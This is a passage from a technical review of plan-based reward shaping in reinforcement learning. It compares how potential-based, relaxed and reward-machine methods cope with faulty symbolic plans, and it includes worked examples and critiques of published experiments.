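The method adds any new transition to the abstract MDP with probability 1, then solves the MDP again and uses the new values as potentials. The agent doesn't have to search rooms or jump between states, so the method can run outside a simulator.

However, P falls whenever the agent doesn't use the transition, whatever the reason, so it doesn't measure how often an action succeeds when the agent tries it. If an agent in the four rooms takes the hallway once every 20 episodes and α is 0.1, the probability of moving from H to G falls from 1 to about 0.14 before the next trip. The abstract value of H falls from 10 to 1.4, although the hallway is always open. The potential therefore favours routes the agent has used recently. The thesis acknowledges that the agent could lose confidence in true facts this way, but reports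 that the final values in its experiments were close to the correct ones.

In the flag maze, this method handled a wider range of errors than the plan-based one. The agent's knowledge combined false flags, missing flags, wrong doors and flags in the wrong rooms, with the errors generated at random for each of 30 runs. In some runs, none of the facts may have been correct. The agent with revision still performed nearly as well as one with correct knowledge. Revision made no difference when the only errors were false flags, which don't hurt an abstract-MDP agent even without revision.

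They then tested the method in a task from the defence company QinetiQ. A small drone searches a building for a villain. It receives a reward of 1,000 for finding him and −50 for being caught. Each of the four buildings has a safe route. Off that route, the chance of detection is 40–60% in rooms and 70–90% in corridors. The domain model contained two to five errors, such as a missing room or a dangerous corridor marked as safe.

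The agent with revision soon matched the correctly informed one in all four buildings. Without revision, it needed about 1,000 episodes in most of them and over 4,000 to start improving in the hardest. Efthymiadis and colleagues report that all the agents, even those without shaping, performed equally well after 15,000 episodes. In this task, the wrong model slowed learning but didn't prevent the agents from learning a good policy. But the charts stop at about 3,000 episodes because performance reportedly didn't change after that, which is hard to reconcile with the improvement that began after 4,000.

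Solving the MDP repeatedly can also be slow. Some MDPs in the thesis had more than 100,000 states and took over five minutes to solve, and the slowest took 17 minutes. At five minutes per episode, 50,000 episodes would take about 174 days, so a program would have to replan less often or start each calculation from the previous solution.

### When another agent takes the flag

With a second agent, the assumption that only the first agent changes the environment no longer holds. If the second agent collects flag C first, the first agent's plan fails just as if the flag didn't exist. Deleting the flag would be the wrong repair, though, because it returns in the next episode and the second agent may leave it there.

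The repair is unnecessary when each agent has its own potential from an abstract MDP, because the abstract MDP contains many paths. In the thesis, this worked as well in two mazes with 12 flags as in the one with six, but every test used only two agents.

### Repairing the model in newer systems

Some newer systems still use a fixed plan during training. *Learning from Less*, for example, gives no plan reward to an agent that skips a step, so if one step is impossible, the agent can't earn the rewards for any of the later ones.

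By contrast, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Imagination*, repair the domain model and use the repaired model to generate new rewards. Their simulated robot arm has to put a can in a bin, and then something in its surroundings changes. For example, a locked door may block the bin, so the arm has to operate a sensor before it can push the door open.

When an action fails, the program excludes that case from the domain model. It then learns new symbolic actions from what the arm does. Facts that change become an action's effects, and facts that are always true beforehand become its preconditions. The program also generalizes across objects, so after the arm has picked up an apple, the planner may produce plans in which the arm picks up an orange.

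The planner combines these actions into a plan, and the arm gets a reward for each transition in the plan that it completes. For other moves, it gets a curiosity reward, which is larger when the result is harder to predict. If the average reward doesn't improve, the program multiplies the cost of the actions in the plan by 1.05, so that the planner eventually tries another route. Doubling the cost takes about 14 increases in a row.

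Lorang and colleagues tested five changes with ten runs per method, each lasting up to 500,000 steps. Their method matched or beat earlier combinations of planning and learning on final success in all five cases, and adapted fastest in four. Reinforcement learning without a planner never succeeded. But adapting still took tens of thousands of steps, and the growing list of learned actions slowed planning. The program doesn't test whether its generalizations are true before using them in a plan.

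These rewards are not differences of potentials, so the 1999 theorem doesn't cover them. The repair doesn't depend on this kind of reward, so a program could instead number the states of each repaired plan and use those numbers as potentials, as Efthymiadis and colleagues did in the flag maze.

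## How should the potential grow along a long or faulty plan?

Numbering the states of a plan orders them but doesn't determine how far apart their potentials should be. The potentials could be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 10, 100, 1,000, and neither choice changes the optimal policy. But an agent can learn quickly with one and not at all with the other, especially when the plan is long.

### What makes a potential useful?

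Müller and colleagues set three conditions for an agent whose only task reward is R at the goal. Reaching a new plan step should earn a positive reward, waiting at the same step shouldn't, and entering the goal shouldn't cost the agent anything overall. If Φᵢ is the potential of the current plan step and Φᵢ₊₁ that of the next, and the terminal potential is zero, the conditions are

γΦᵢ₊₁ − Φᵢ > 0

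γΦᵢ − Φᵢ ≤ 0

R − Φᵢ ≥ 0

Any potential that is never negative meets the second condition, and the third caps the potential at the goal reward. The first is harder to meet because it requires Φᵢ/Φᵢ₊₁ to be below γ. If the potential is proportional to the step number, the ratio from step 10 to step 11 is 10/11, and it approaches 1 as the plan gets longer. At γ = 0.99, the shaping reward is zero for reaching step 100 and negative for reaching any later step.

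Few plans have 100 steps, but the trouble starts much earlier. The next subgoal is usually many moves away, and each move on the way costs (1 − γ) times the current potential. Müller and colleagues therefore calculate how many moves n the agent can make after reaching a subgoal before its total shaping reward, counted from the move that reached it, turns negative. The discounted rewards cancel in the usual way:

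[γΦᵢ₊₁ − Φᵢ] + γ(γ − 1)Φᵢ₊₁ + … + γⁿ(γ − 1)Φᵢ₊₁ = γⁿ⁺¹Φᵢ₊₁ − Φᵢ

Setting the result to zero gives

n = log_γ(Φᵢ/Φᵢ₊₁) − 1

In the four rooms, where γ is 0.9 and rooms B and C have potentials of 2 and 4, n is 5.6. Entering C adds 1.6 and each wait there subtracts 0.4, so the discounted total stays positive for five waits and turns negative at the sixth.

The formula also applies to the walk towards a subgoal. If the next subgoal is d moves away, the agent earns γᵈΦᵢ₊₁ − Φᵢ in total on the way, which is positive only if d is less than n + 1. When estimates start at zero, a walk with a negative total can look worse to the agent than actions it has never tried.

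### Linear and exponential growth

The linear potential that Müller and colleagues tested is R × step/|P|, where |P| is the number of steps in the plan. Their alternative grows exponentially:

Φ = R × b^step / b^|P|

Each plan step multiplies the potential by the base b, so Φᵢ/Φᵢ₊₁ is 1/b at every step. The first condition then becomes b > 1/γ for a plan of any length. They chose b = 32. The table gives the approximate value of n at γ = 0.99.

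| From step | To step | Linear potential | Exponential, base 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 68 | 344 |
| 5 | 6 | 17 | 344 |
| 10 | 11 | 8 | 344 |
| 20 | 21 | 4 | 344 |
| 50 | 51 | 1 | 344 |

Multiplying the linear potentials by a constant, such as Devlin and Kudenko's scaling factor ω, wouldn't help, because n depends only on the ratio of the potentials.

A faulty plan can make the problem worse. If the planner puts ten useless steps at the start, the original second step becomes the twelfth, and with linear growth the agent's allowance after reaching it drops from 68 moves to 8. With exponential growth, the allowance is still 344 moves.

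Exponential growth also allows more moves for skipping an impossible step. If the agent can't complete step 11 and goes directly from step 10 to step 12, n is about 17 with the linear potential and 689 with the exponential one. However, the formula also allows many moves for a useless subgoal. An agent that picks up a key that opens nothing can wander for 344 moves before the detour has a negative total.

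### Tests in four tasks

Müller and colleagues compared the two potentials with Q-learning that used no plan and with ASGRL, a method from an earlier study that trains separate policies for successive subgoals. All the learners stored their estimates in tables. They trained each method ten times per task, for 500,000 steps per run, with γ = 0.99 and at most 2,000 steps per episode.

In the Mario task, the agent has to fetch two keys from a lower level and bring them up to a door. A tube leads only down, and a ladder breaks after one use, so the agent should take the tube down and the ladder up. The plan omits the tube and the second key, which is hidden in a box. In the plan, the agent uses the ladder both ways, which would leave it stuck on the lower level.

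The household robot has to unlock two doors, recharge and reach the goal. Its plan has the right steps in the right order but allows any key for any door. The over-planned version adds ten useless steps in the first room, which lead the robot on a detour to a key that opens nothing.

The Minecraft agent has to harvest grass with shears. Before it can make them, it must make a wooden pickaxe, then a stone pickaxe, and then get iron. The plan requires it to collect four pieces of wood, then make three planks, then two sticks, which is impossible because the agent can carry only one of each item. The episode ends if the agent steps into a lake of lava.

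| Task | No plan | ASGRL | Linear potential | Exponential potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | Already does well | Usually slightly better | Usually slightly better | Usually slightly better |
| Household | Reliable in 40% of runs | More reliable | Reliable by the end | Reliable, and faster |
| Over-planned household | Same task, no plan used | Slightly slower than with the shorter plan | Success rate of zero throughout | Best success rate |
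| Minecraft | Never succeeds | Never succeeds | One run succeeds, unreliably | All ten runs reliable after 150,000 steps |

The over-planned household gives the clearest comparison because it differs from the ordinary household only in its ten extra plan steps. In the ordinary household, agents with the linear potential avoided the later plan steps at first but recovered. With the longer plan, they did not recover within the training budget. Müller and colleagues say that the linear potential penalizes reaching later subgoals. At γ = 0.99, reaching a subgoal would itself be penalized only with about 100 plan steps, so the penalty for the moves between subgoals is a more likely cause.

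ASGRL failed in Minecraft because it needs at least one successful route that follows the plan's order, and none existed. The agent with the exponential potential could skip the impossible repetitions and collect more wood later, after it had used up the first piece.

Linear growth can work on a plan of this length. It worked for DynaQ with the 16-step plan in the flag maze, where the rooms were small and the learner made simulated updates. The distance between subgoals and the choice of learner both matter, so plan length alone doesn't determine whether linear growth works.

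The tests measured how often the agent reached the goal, not how many moves it took. An agent that visited all ten useless places in the household before going to the goal would have counted as a success. According to the theorem, the best policy skips those places, but the success rates don't show whether the agents learned to skip them.

The reported training schedule is also hard to reconcile with the Minecraft results, where every agent with the exponential potential succeeded and the agents without a plan never did. According to the paper, the share of random moves starts at 100% and is multiplied by 0.95 each time the agent reaches the goal. If so, the agent moves entirely at random until its first success, and it needs 14 successes before more than half its moves follow its estimates. Shaping could then change what the agent learns from its random moves but couldn't guide it to that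 first success in training, unless successes during the evaluation runs also lowered the share of random moves.

### Why an earlier study found shaping unreliable

Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), who introduced ASGRL in *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity*, also tested plan-based shaping for comparison, and it failed in all three of their environments. They attributed the failure to the difficulty of long tasks and argued that an agent needs to keep the division into subgoals. Müller and colleagues attribute it to the way the earlier study implemented the potential.

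That potential was the number of landmarks the agent had achieved, where a landmark is a fact that every valid plan makes true at some point. The reward for success was 1. An agent that had found a key and opened a door had a potential of 2, so if the terminal potential were zero, it would receive 1 − 2 = −1 for entering the goal, which breaks the third condition. Müller and colleagues instead divide by the length of the plan, so that the potential never exceeds the goal reward, and set the potential to zero whenever an episode ends.

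The explanation is plausible, but Müller and colleagues also changed the schedule for random moves. They didn't report a run with the raw landmark count and the new schedule, which would have separated the effects of the two changes.

### What a base of 32 does to the early steps

Dividing by b^|P| keeps the largest potential at the size of the goal reward, but it makes the early ones extremely small. With a 15-step plan, a base of 32 and a goal reward of 1, the potential at step 1 is

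32/32¹⁵ = 32⁻¹⁴ ≈ 8.5 × 10⁻²²

or about 10⁻²¹ of the goal reward. The potential is 0.00000003 at step 10, 0.001 at step 13 and 0.03 at step 14.

This does no harm when the value estimates are stored in a table. They all start at exactly zero, and a greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate even if the margin is 10⁻²¹. Once the agent has found the goal, real rewards soon outweigh these tiny numbers.

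A neural network's Q-values don't start at exactly zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko's 2025 paper, reports that untrained networks for two simple control tasks usually gave Q-values between −1 and 1, depending on their random weights. A difference of 10⁻²¹ would be undetectable among errors of that size. Even if training reduced the errors to 0.001, only the last plan step or two before the goal would stand out, so the agent would in effect have a sparse reward again for most of the plan. I know of no reason to expect larger networks to avoid this, since the problem is the size of the signal.

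A much smaller base would avoid the problem. If plan steps are typically D moves apart, the total discounted shaping reward for walking to the next step is positive as long as b is above γ⁻ᴰ. For steps 30 moves apart at γ = 0.99, a base of just over 1.35 is enough.

| Base | n at γ = 0.99 | Potential at step 1 of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 29 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 68 | 0.00006 |
| 32 | 344 | 8.5 × 10⁻²² |

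With b = γ⁻ᴰ, the potential is R times γ raised to the number of moves remaining, which is almost exactly the discounted value of reaching the goal from that point. The potential should therefore grow exponentially in a discounted task, for the same reason that Gehring and colleagues discounted their heuristics. A base of 32 also gives exponential growth, but it implies that plan steps are 345 moves apart. A 15-step plan would then take over 5,000 moves, but the episodes in these tests stopped after 2,000.

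The small base works less well when the plan is faulty. If the plan leaves out a detour and the next subgoal is 50 moves away instead of 30, the walk again has a negative total. A designer who distrusts the plan therefore has a reason to choose a larger base, although this weakens the signal in the early steps.

Müller and colleagues varied the base only in the ordinary household. With bases up to 1/γ, or about 1.01, the agent never solved the task. With every larger base they tested, it reached a success rate between 0.8 and 1.0, and the differences were small enough to be noise. Their results therefore give little reason to use a base as high as 32.

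### Starting estimates and a constant shift

The conditions so far assume that all estimates start at zero and that ordinary moves earn nothing. Müller and Kudenko drop both assumptions. Suppose every estimate starts at Q₀ and an ordinary move has a task reward of r. The first time a Q-learning agent tries an action, its estimate rises only if

r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

A good potential should make this true for moves to a higher potential and false for moves that stay level or go down.

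Even a perfect potential can fail this test. In a 25 by 25 grid, Müller and Kudenko used the optimal value of each state as its potential, so every optimal move earned a reward of zero and every other move earned less. Agents whose estimates started at 1 or −1 hadn't converged after 100,000 steps. An agent starting at 1 has to try every action, often repeatedly, before the optimal one stands out. If the estimates start at −1, making a poor move can raise the estimate for that move, and the agent then keeps repeating it.

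An initial value of zero worked quickly but took a long time to settle, because an untried action looked as good as an optimal one. The best initial value was slightly below zero. The paper prints it as 0.01, but its explanation makes sense only for −0.01.

A programmer can choose the starting numbers in a table but has much less control over those of a network. Müller and Kudenko therefore shift the potential instead. Subtracting x/(1 − γ) from the potential of every non-terminal state adds x to the reward for every ordinary move. The right shift is

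x = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

For example, if each move has a task reward of −1, γ is 0.99 and estimates start at zero, then x is 1. Without the shift, a move that reaches a plan step with a shaping reward of 0.5 would earn −0.5 in total, and the agent would at first avoid repeating it. Subtracting 100 from all the potentials raises the total to 0.5.

But the terminal potential has to stay at zero, so the agent now gets an extra 100 for ending the episode. This doesn't change the optimal policy, but early in training it can attract the agent to any ending, not just the goal.

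Müller and Kudenko saw this in a grid where the agent had to reach the opposite corner. They gave it a potential based on the exact distance, tried starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1, and trained it for 250,000 steps. When only the goal had a reward, only the matching shift led to the optimal policy. When every move had a reward of −1, again only the matching shift could lead to it, but some runs converged very quickly and others never did. The failed runs kept returning to a place where the program had once stopped an episode after 250 moves.

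With γ = 0.95, the shift there subtracted 20 from every potential, so the agent received an extra 20 when it ran out of time. Treating the time limit as an interruption would remove this bonus.

### The same ideas with neural networks

Müller and Kudenko also tested shifts with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, in ten runs per setting. In their Cart Pole task, the agent earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, and the potential increases as the pole gets closer to vertical. The formula gives a shift of about −1. Agents with a shift of zero or below learned faster and better than agents without shaping, while agents with a positive shift scored close to zero. A positive shift rewards ending the episode, which in this task means letting the pole fall.

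The published three-page version of *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* reports that negative shifts fail on Cart Pole, while the longer version reports the opposite. Both versions give the same formula, which is consistent with the longer version's result.

In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and each step has a reward of −1. The potential was the car's speed, which is an imperfect guide because the car has to slow down whenever it changes direction. The formula gives a shift of about 1. The agent solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and a shift of 1 gave the best policies.

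These results support the shift but not a base of 32 for every plan step. Müller and Kudenko used the same base, but they scaled angles, speeds and distances to between 0 and 1, so the potential apparently grew by a factor of 32 over its whole range. A network can distinguish values across that range. For the potential to grow by the same factor over a 15-step plan, the base per step would be about 1.26.

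The evidence that shaping helps a network on planning problems is mixed. In *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, Chvalovský and Pevný trained PPO agents on tasks from the 2023 International Planning Competition and found that common shaping methods didn't consistently do better than sparse rewards.

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) bound the potential instead of growing it exponentially. They pass the learned potential's output through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and multiply the result by 0.9. This keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1.

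Müller and Kudenko also tested this potential with deliberately wrong advice. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to open a door, they replaced the vision language model with a program that knew which of two images was better but gave the wrong answer a fixed share of the time. They did 20 runs for each share. Learning was clearly faster once at least 60% of the answers were right. With fewer than half right, the agents tended to start out worse than those without shaping, but even with every answer wrong they eventually learned the task and did better overall. They suggest that a wrong potential may still have made the agents explore more.

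The door task is a forgiving test, though. The agent earned 1 for every step the door stayed open, in episodes of 500 steps, so success could be worth far more than the largest false potential. When the only reward comes once, at the end of the plan, there is much less reward to outweigh bad advice.

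## What is gained by letting the plan change the optimum?

Potential-based shaping eventually cancels every reward it adds, so an agent that follows the plan without reaching the goal gains nothing overall. Some methods let the agent keep these rewards, or restrict it to actions that fit the plan. These methods lose the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same, usually in exchange for faster learning.

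### Ending up in the same place

Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint, in *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, require only that the agent ends up where the optimal policy would take it. Their "optimal final volume" is the smallest set of states that is certain to contain an optimal agent at every step after some finite time. A shaped reward preserves the final volume if the best policy under that reward also settles inside this set, even if it takes a different route there.

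In the four rooms, suppose G no longer ends the episode. The agent can stay there and earns 1 for every move into or within G. With γ = 0.9, these rewards are worth 10 on arrival, the same as before. The agent also earns 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 for each move that ends in A, B or C respectively, and it keeps these rewards. It earns nothing for entering the hallway H, because H is not in the plan.

| Behaviour from room A | Task reward only | With plan rewards |
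|---|---|---|
| Hallway, then stay in G | 9 | 9 |
| Planned route, then stay in G | 8.1 | 9.04 |
| Walk to C and stay there | 0 | 5.8 |

The planned route is now optimal, although it is one move longer than the route through the hallway. The agent still settles in G, so the final volume is the same.

The theorem of Schubert and colleagues covers tasks that give a reward of 1 for each step in a target region and 0 elsewhere. The shaped reward must also be 1 in that region and at most Δ elsewhere, where Δ is less than 1. An agent that stays outside then earns at most Δ/(1 − γ). If none of the rewards are negative, an agent that reaches the region on move t₀ and stays there earns at least γ^(t₀−1)/(1 − γ). Going to the region is therefore better whenever

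γ^(t₀−1) > Δ

A discount factor γ close enough to 1 always satisfies this condition. The theorem allows the designer to raise γ to meet it, but potential-based shaping does not.

The guarantee holds only if the agent keeps earning rewards at the goal. If entering G gave a single reward of 1 and ended the episode, waiting in C would be worth 0.6/0.1 = 6, and the agent would never enter G.

It also allows long detours. Suppose Δ = 0.5, γ = 0.9, and the shortest route to the target takes seven moves and earns no reward before the target. A route that earns 0.5 on every move before the target is better even if it takes 27 moves.

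The published proof has a gap when the target region has separate parts. Suppose one target is two moves away, with no reward on the way, and another is three moves away, with a reward of 0.9 for each of the first two moves. The nearer target is optimal under the task's own reward. Under the shaped reward, the farther one is better by 0.9 − 0.1γ, which is positive for any discount factor γ. The proof shows that the agent reaches the target region, but not that it reaches the part that is optimal under the task's own reward.

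A wrong plan can also keep the agent away from the goal if γ is too low. Suppose a false plan leads to an empty room where each move earns 0.6, and the real goal is 20 moves away with no plan rewards in between. At γ = 0.9, staying in the room is worth 6 and going to the goal is worth 1.35, so the agent stays. At γ = 0.99, staying is worth 60 and going is worth 82.6, so the agent leaves. Schubert and colleagues warn that a "globally wrong" plan could be useless or misleading for exploration.

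### Pushing a box with a rough plan

Schubert and colleagues explain the faster learning with a small example in which an agent has to walk right to a flag and then grab it. So far, the agent has only walked all the way left or all the way right, and its current policy is always to go right. With γ = 0.7 and a potential of 0.5 at the flag, the agent earns 0.35 for reaching the flag. Each further move there gives a reward of −0.15, and after discounting, these penalties cancel the 0.35, so the agent sees no reason to prefer going right. Its estimate is accurate, because a policy that never grabs the flag has no value. If the agent instead earns 0.5 for each move at the flag, with nothing subtracted later, going right immediately looks better.

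Their main experiment used a simulated robot that had to push a box to a marked position on a table. They wrote a plan by hand as a sequence of L states, using a model without noise. The robot couldn't follow this plan exactly, because one in ten of its movements was random. Outside the target region it earned

½ × (k + 1)/L × exp(−d²/2σ²)

where k is the number of the nearest plan state, counting from 0, d is the distance to that state, and σ is 0.2. The reward rises as the robot gets closer to the plan and moves further along it.

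They trained 40 agents with each kind of reward. They counted an agent as consistently successful if, over 30 test episodes, the box ended up on average within 0.1 units of the target on a table 3 units wide. Some agents with the plan reward succeeded consistently after about 300 training episodes. None of those with potential-based shaping or no shaping did so even after 1,500. The plan reward also did better in other pushing tasks and in tasks where the robot had to pick up a disk. With a different learning algorithm, PPO, its advantage was small in an easy pushing task and larger in a harder one.

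However, the potential in this comparison was probably poorly suited to γ = 0.9. It was 50 times the function above, so it could reach 25, while staying at the target forever is worth only 10. Because it also grew linearly along the plan, even a robot exactly on the plan would get a positive shaping reward for the last move only if that move covered more than a tenth of the plan. Schubert and colleagues compared several values of σ, but they describe the factor of 50 as a way to bring the two rewards to a similar scale. They did not test a potential that grows exponentially, so a better potential might have narrowed the gap.

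The experiments also succeeded beyond the range the theorem guarantees. With Δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, its condition covers only targets within seven steps, in which the robot can move at most 0.7 in any direction. Schubert and colleagues prove a weaker condition for rewards that rise in levels, each 1/Δ times the previous one. If the agent can always reach the next level within w steps, then γ^(w−1) > Δ is enough. The robot's reward rises smoothly, not in such levels, so this result helps to explain the success but doesn't guarantee it.

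*Learning to Execute* (2021) uses the same shaping to train one policy that takes a plan as input and can carry out several plans for the same goal. The policy learned from far less experience than hindsight experience replay needed.

### Several skills for each landmark

Guan and colleagues designed ASGRL for domain models that are incomplete or partly wrong. The method uses the plan to divide the task into parts. In their version of the household task, the robot has only one door to get through, and the domain model again assumes that any key will work. It also assumes that the door stays open, but in reality the door closes behind the robot.

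ASGRL needs at least one successful route that makes the relevant facts true in the same order as some plan, but no plan has to work exactly as written. Nobody knows in advance which plan that is, so the method uses only landmarks (facts that every valid plan makes true) and the orderings that all plans share, since these also hold for the useful plan. In the household task, the robot must have a key before it can open the door, and the door must be open before the robot reaches the final room.

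The program then trains several policies, called skills, for each landmark, because one isn't enough. For example, opening the door uses up the battery's charge, so a robot that goes straight from the key to the door gets stuck. The domain model may not include the battery, but if different skills open the door in different situations, one of them may have visited the charger first.

To make the skills differ, the program gives each one a reward when it reaches its landmark:

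1 + α ln p

Here p is the probability that this skill, rather than another, produced the final state. If α = 1 and two equally common skills always end in the same state, p is ½ and each earns a reward of 0.31. If one of them reaches a state that no other skill does, it earns 1. The program keeps the penalty smaller than 1, so the reward for reaching the landmark is always positive.

A second learner, the meta-controller, chooses which skill to use for each landmark. In principle it is rewarded only for reaching the goal, but in practice Guan and colleagues also gave it a reward of 1 for every landmark.

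ASGRL solved the household, Minecraft and Mario tasks with high success rates. A version with only one skill per landmark failed in all of them. In the household task, for example, it learned to pick up the nearest key, which was the wrong one. When the domain model was complete and correct, the single-skill version also succeeded every time, so the extra skills matter mainly when the model is incomplete.

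The method guarantees at most that the agent can reach the goal. In the four rooms, if the domain model omits the hallway H, every plan goes through B and C, so both are landmarks. The meta-controller must then start with a skill that ends in B, and no sequence of skills takes the agent from A through H to G. More training can't fix this because the optimal route isn't an option. Müller and colleagues note that choosing from the agent's basic moves at every level would restore the guarantee of optimality, but this takes a lot of computation.

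For the same reason, ASGRL doesn't learn to skip useless landmarks. It also counts any difference between states as diversity, so if the robot could switch a lamp on and off, some skills might differ only in whether the lamp is on. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that irrelevant features can make learning inefficient in large environments.

### When the plan defines the task

A reward machine makes the plan part of the task, whereas the methods so far use the plan as advice about a task that already has its own reward. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the reward machine as an automaton that can give a reward each time it moves to a new stage. The agent learns how to act in every combination of environment state and stage.

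In the four rooms, a machine that requires B, then C, then G gives no reward for taking the hallway. When the agent stores its estimates in a table, the learning algorithm of Toro Icarte and colleagues is guaranteed to converge to the best policy for the machine. But if the designer cares only about reaching G, that policy makes an unnecessary move.

*Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by specifying only the final state. The user writes a goal such as "coffee delivered and mail delivered", and a program generates the reward. The paper gives three combinations of reward and discount factor, each with a theorem about the optimal policy.

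| Reward | Discount factor | What the optimal policy achieves, according to the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty for every action | 1 | Lowest expected cost of reaching the goal |
| 1 at the goal only | Below 1 | Fewest expected steps to the goal |
| 1 at the goal only | 1 | Highest probability of reaching the goal |

The first two theorems assume that some policy is certain to reach the goal from every state. The second theorem holds when actions are deterministic but can fail when they aren't. Suppose one route always takes five moves, while another takes one move nine times in ten and 50 moves otherwise. The second route is slower on average, at 5.9 moves, but discounting at γ = 0.9 gives it a higher expected return, 0.90 compared with 0.66.

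The plan then serves as instructions. The program trains a policy for each symbolic action, and a meta-controller guided by the plan chooses among these policies. Illanes and colleagues report that the agent learned good behaviour up to ten times faster than standard reinforcement learning because it could reuse the policies in new tasks. But the theorems are about the reward, so they don't guarantee that an agent restricted to the instructions will find the optimal policy.

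### Allowing every plan

A partial-order plan allows more freedom than a fixed sequence because it specifies only which actions must come before others. For example, to build an iron bridge in a Minecraft-like game, the agent must collect wood and iron before using the factory, but it can collect them in either order. This plan still rules out a rope bridge, which needs wood and grass.

Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, build one reward machine from all the partial-order plans for a goal. The machine records the symbolic states the agent has passed through and advances as long as some plan fits them. The reward is −1 until the agent reaches the goal and 0 when it does.

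They prove that the best policy for this machine is at least as good as the best policy for a machine built from any single plan. That policy is also optimal for the task itself if the domain model is "adequate", meaning that an optimal policy makes the facts of some plan true in a permitted order. The four-room model without the hallway isn't adequate. The machine would allow every plan in the model, but none of them goes through H.

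Varricchione and colleagues tested three tasks on ten maps of 41 by 41 cells, with ten million training steps per agent. In all three tasks, agents with the permissive machine ended up with higher rewards than the median agent trained on a single plan, but they took longer to converge. They were slowest when the agent could collect either gold or a gem, the task with the most plans. On one of its maps, the results were as follows:

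| Plans allowed | Moves needed after training |
|---|---|
| All | 60 |
| Gem only | 60 |
| Gold, using a rope bridge | 63 |
| Gold, using an iron bridge | Never finished |

The gem plan alone did as well as the permissive machine. The advantage of allowing all plans is that the designer doesn't have to know which one suits the map and starting position. However, the number of partial-order plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions, so Varricchione and colleagues suggest using a varied selection of them in larger domains.

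A false plan does the most damage when it defines the task. If the only plan in the machine goes through a blocked door, the agent can never complete that plan, and it has no separate task reward to lead it to another route.

### Looking less far ahead

A heuristic can also replace part of what the agent would otherwise have to learn about the distant future. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan propose this in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their method takes an estimate h(s) of each state's value and a number λ between 0 and 1. It changes both the reward and the discount factor:

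new reward = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

new discount factor = λγ

With λ = 1, the agent has the original task. With λ = 0, it looks only one move ahead and relies on the heuristic for the rest. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 1, the agent in effect looks about 100 moves ahead, since 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Lowering λ to 0.9 reduces this to about nine moves, so the agent has much less to learn about each state.

The method is closely related to potential-based shaping. For an agent with discount factor λγ, adding λγh(s′) − h(s) doesn't change the optimal policy. The total reward is then

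r + γh(s′) − h(s)

This is the ordinary potential-based reward with h as the potential, except that the agent's discount factor is λγ instead of γ. The mismatch is deliberate here, though it is usually a programming error.

A perfect heuristic leaves the values unchanged for any λ, but errors in the heuristic can change the optimal policy. In the original four rooms, where entering G ends the episode, suppose the planner's model omits the hallway. The planner assigns values of 8.1, 9 and 10 to A, B and C, and 0 to H. Moving from A to B is worth 8.1 for any λ, while moving to H is worth 9λ, so the agent takes the hallway only if λ is above 0.9.

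A value that is too high can be worse. Suppose the heuristic assigns a value of 20 to an empty side room D next to A. With λ = 0.5, each entry into D adds 0.45 × 20 = 9 to the agent's reward. Going back and forth between A and D is then worth 13.3, more than any route to the goal.

*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* concludes that learning benefits from heuristics that planners would call inadmissible. An admissible heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost, so it tends to make states look better than they are. An inadmissible one can make them look worse. The agent may then miss a shortcut, but it is less likely to be drawn to a worthless room.

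An experiment with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, varied λ to find out why the method learned faster. The paper attributes the faster learning to the combination of the shorter horizon and the heuristic's guidance. A programmer can raise λ to 1 during training, which restores the original task.

### Is the trade worth it?

One argument for changing the optimum is that some plan steps are requirements. Guan and colleagues point out that a symbolic model can include human preferences and safety constraints as well as facts about the environment. If room B contains a safety check that isn't part of the task's reward, potential-based shaping preserves an optimal policy that skips it.

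But a plan reward is an unreliable way to enforce a requirement. With plan rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the agent goes through B because the planned route is better by 0.04. Adding a room with no plan reward between C and G would reduce the planned route's value to 8.23, and the agent would take the hallway and skip the check. A reward machine that gives no reward until the agent has passed through B is safer. The designer can then use potential-based shaping to help the agent learn the task that the machine defines.

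The other argument is that learning good behaviour soon may be more useful than learning optimal behaviour much later. Schubert and colleagues say that many robotics applications don't need strict optimality. If training will stop before an agent with potential-based shaping has found the hallway, a method that teaches the planned route in a tenth of the time loses nothing by changing the optimum.

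The disadvantage appears when training continues. An agent with potential-based shaping can still discover the hallway and switch to it, but under the changed reward the planned route remains optimal however long the agent trains. Removing the plan rewards later makes the hallway optimal again, though an agent that has settled on the planned route may be slow to switch.

The size of the loss in practice is also unclear. Schubert and colleagues measured how close the box ended up to its target, so their results don't show how much longer the robot's routes were than the best ones.
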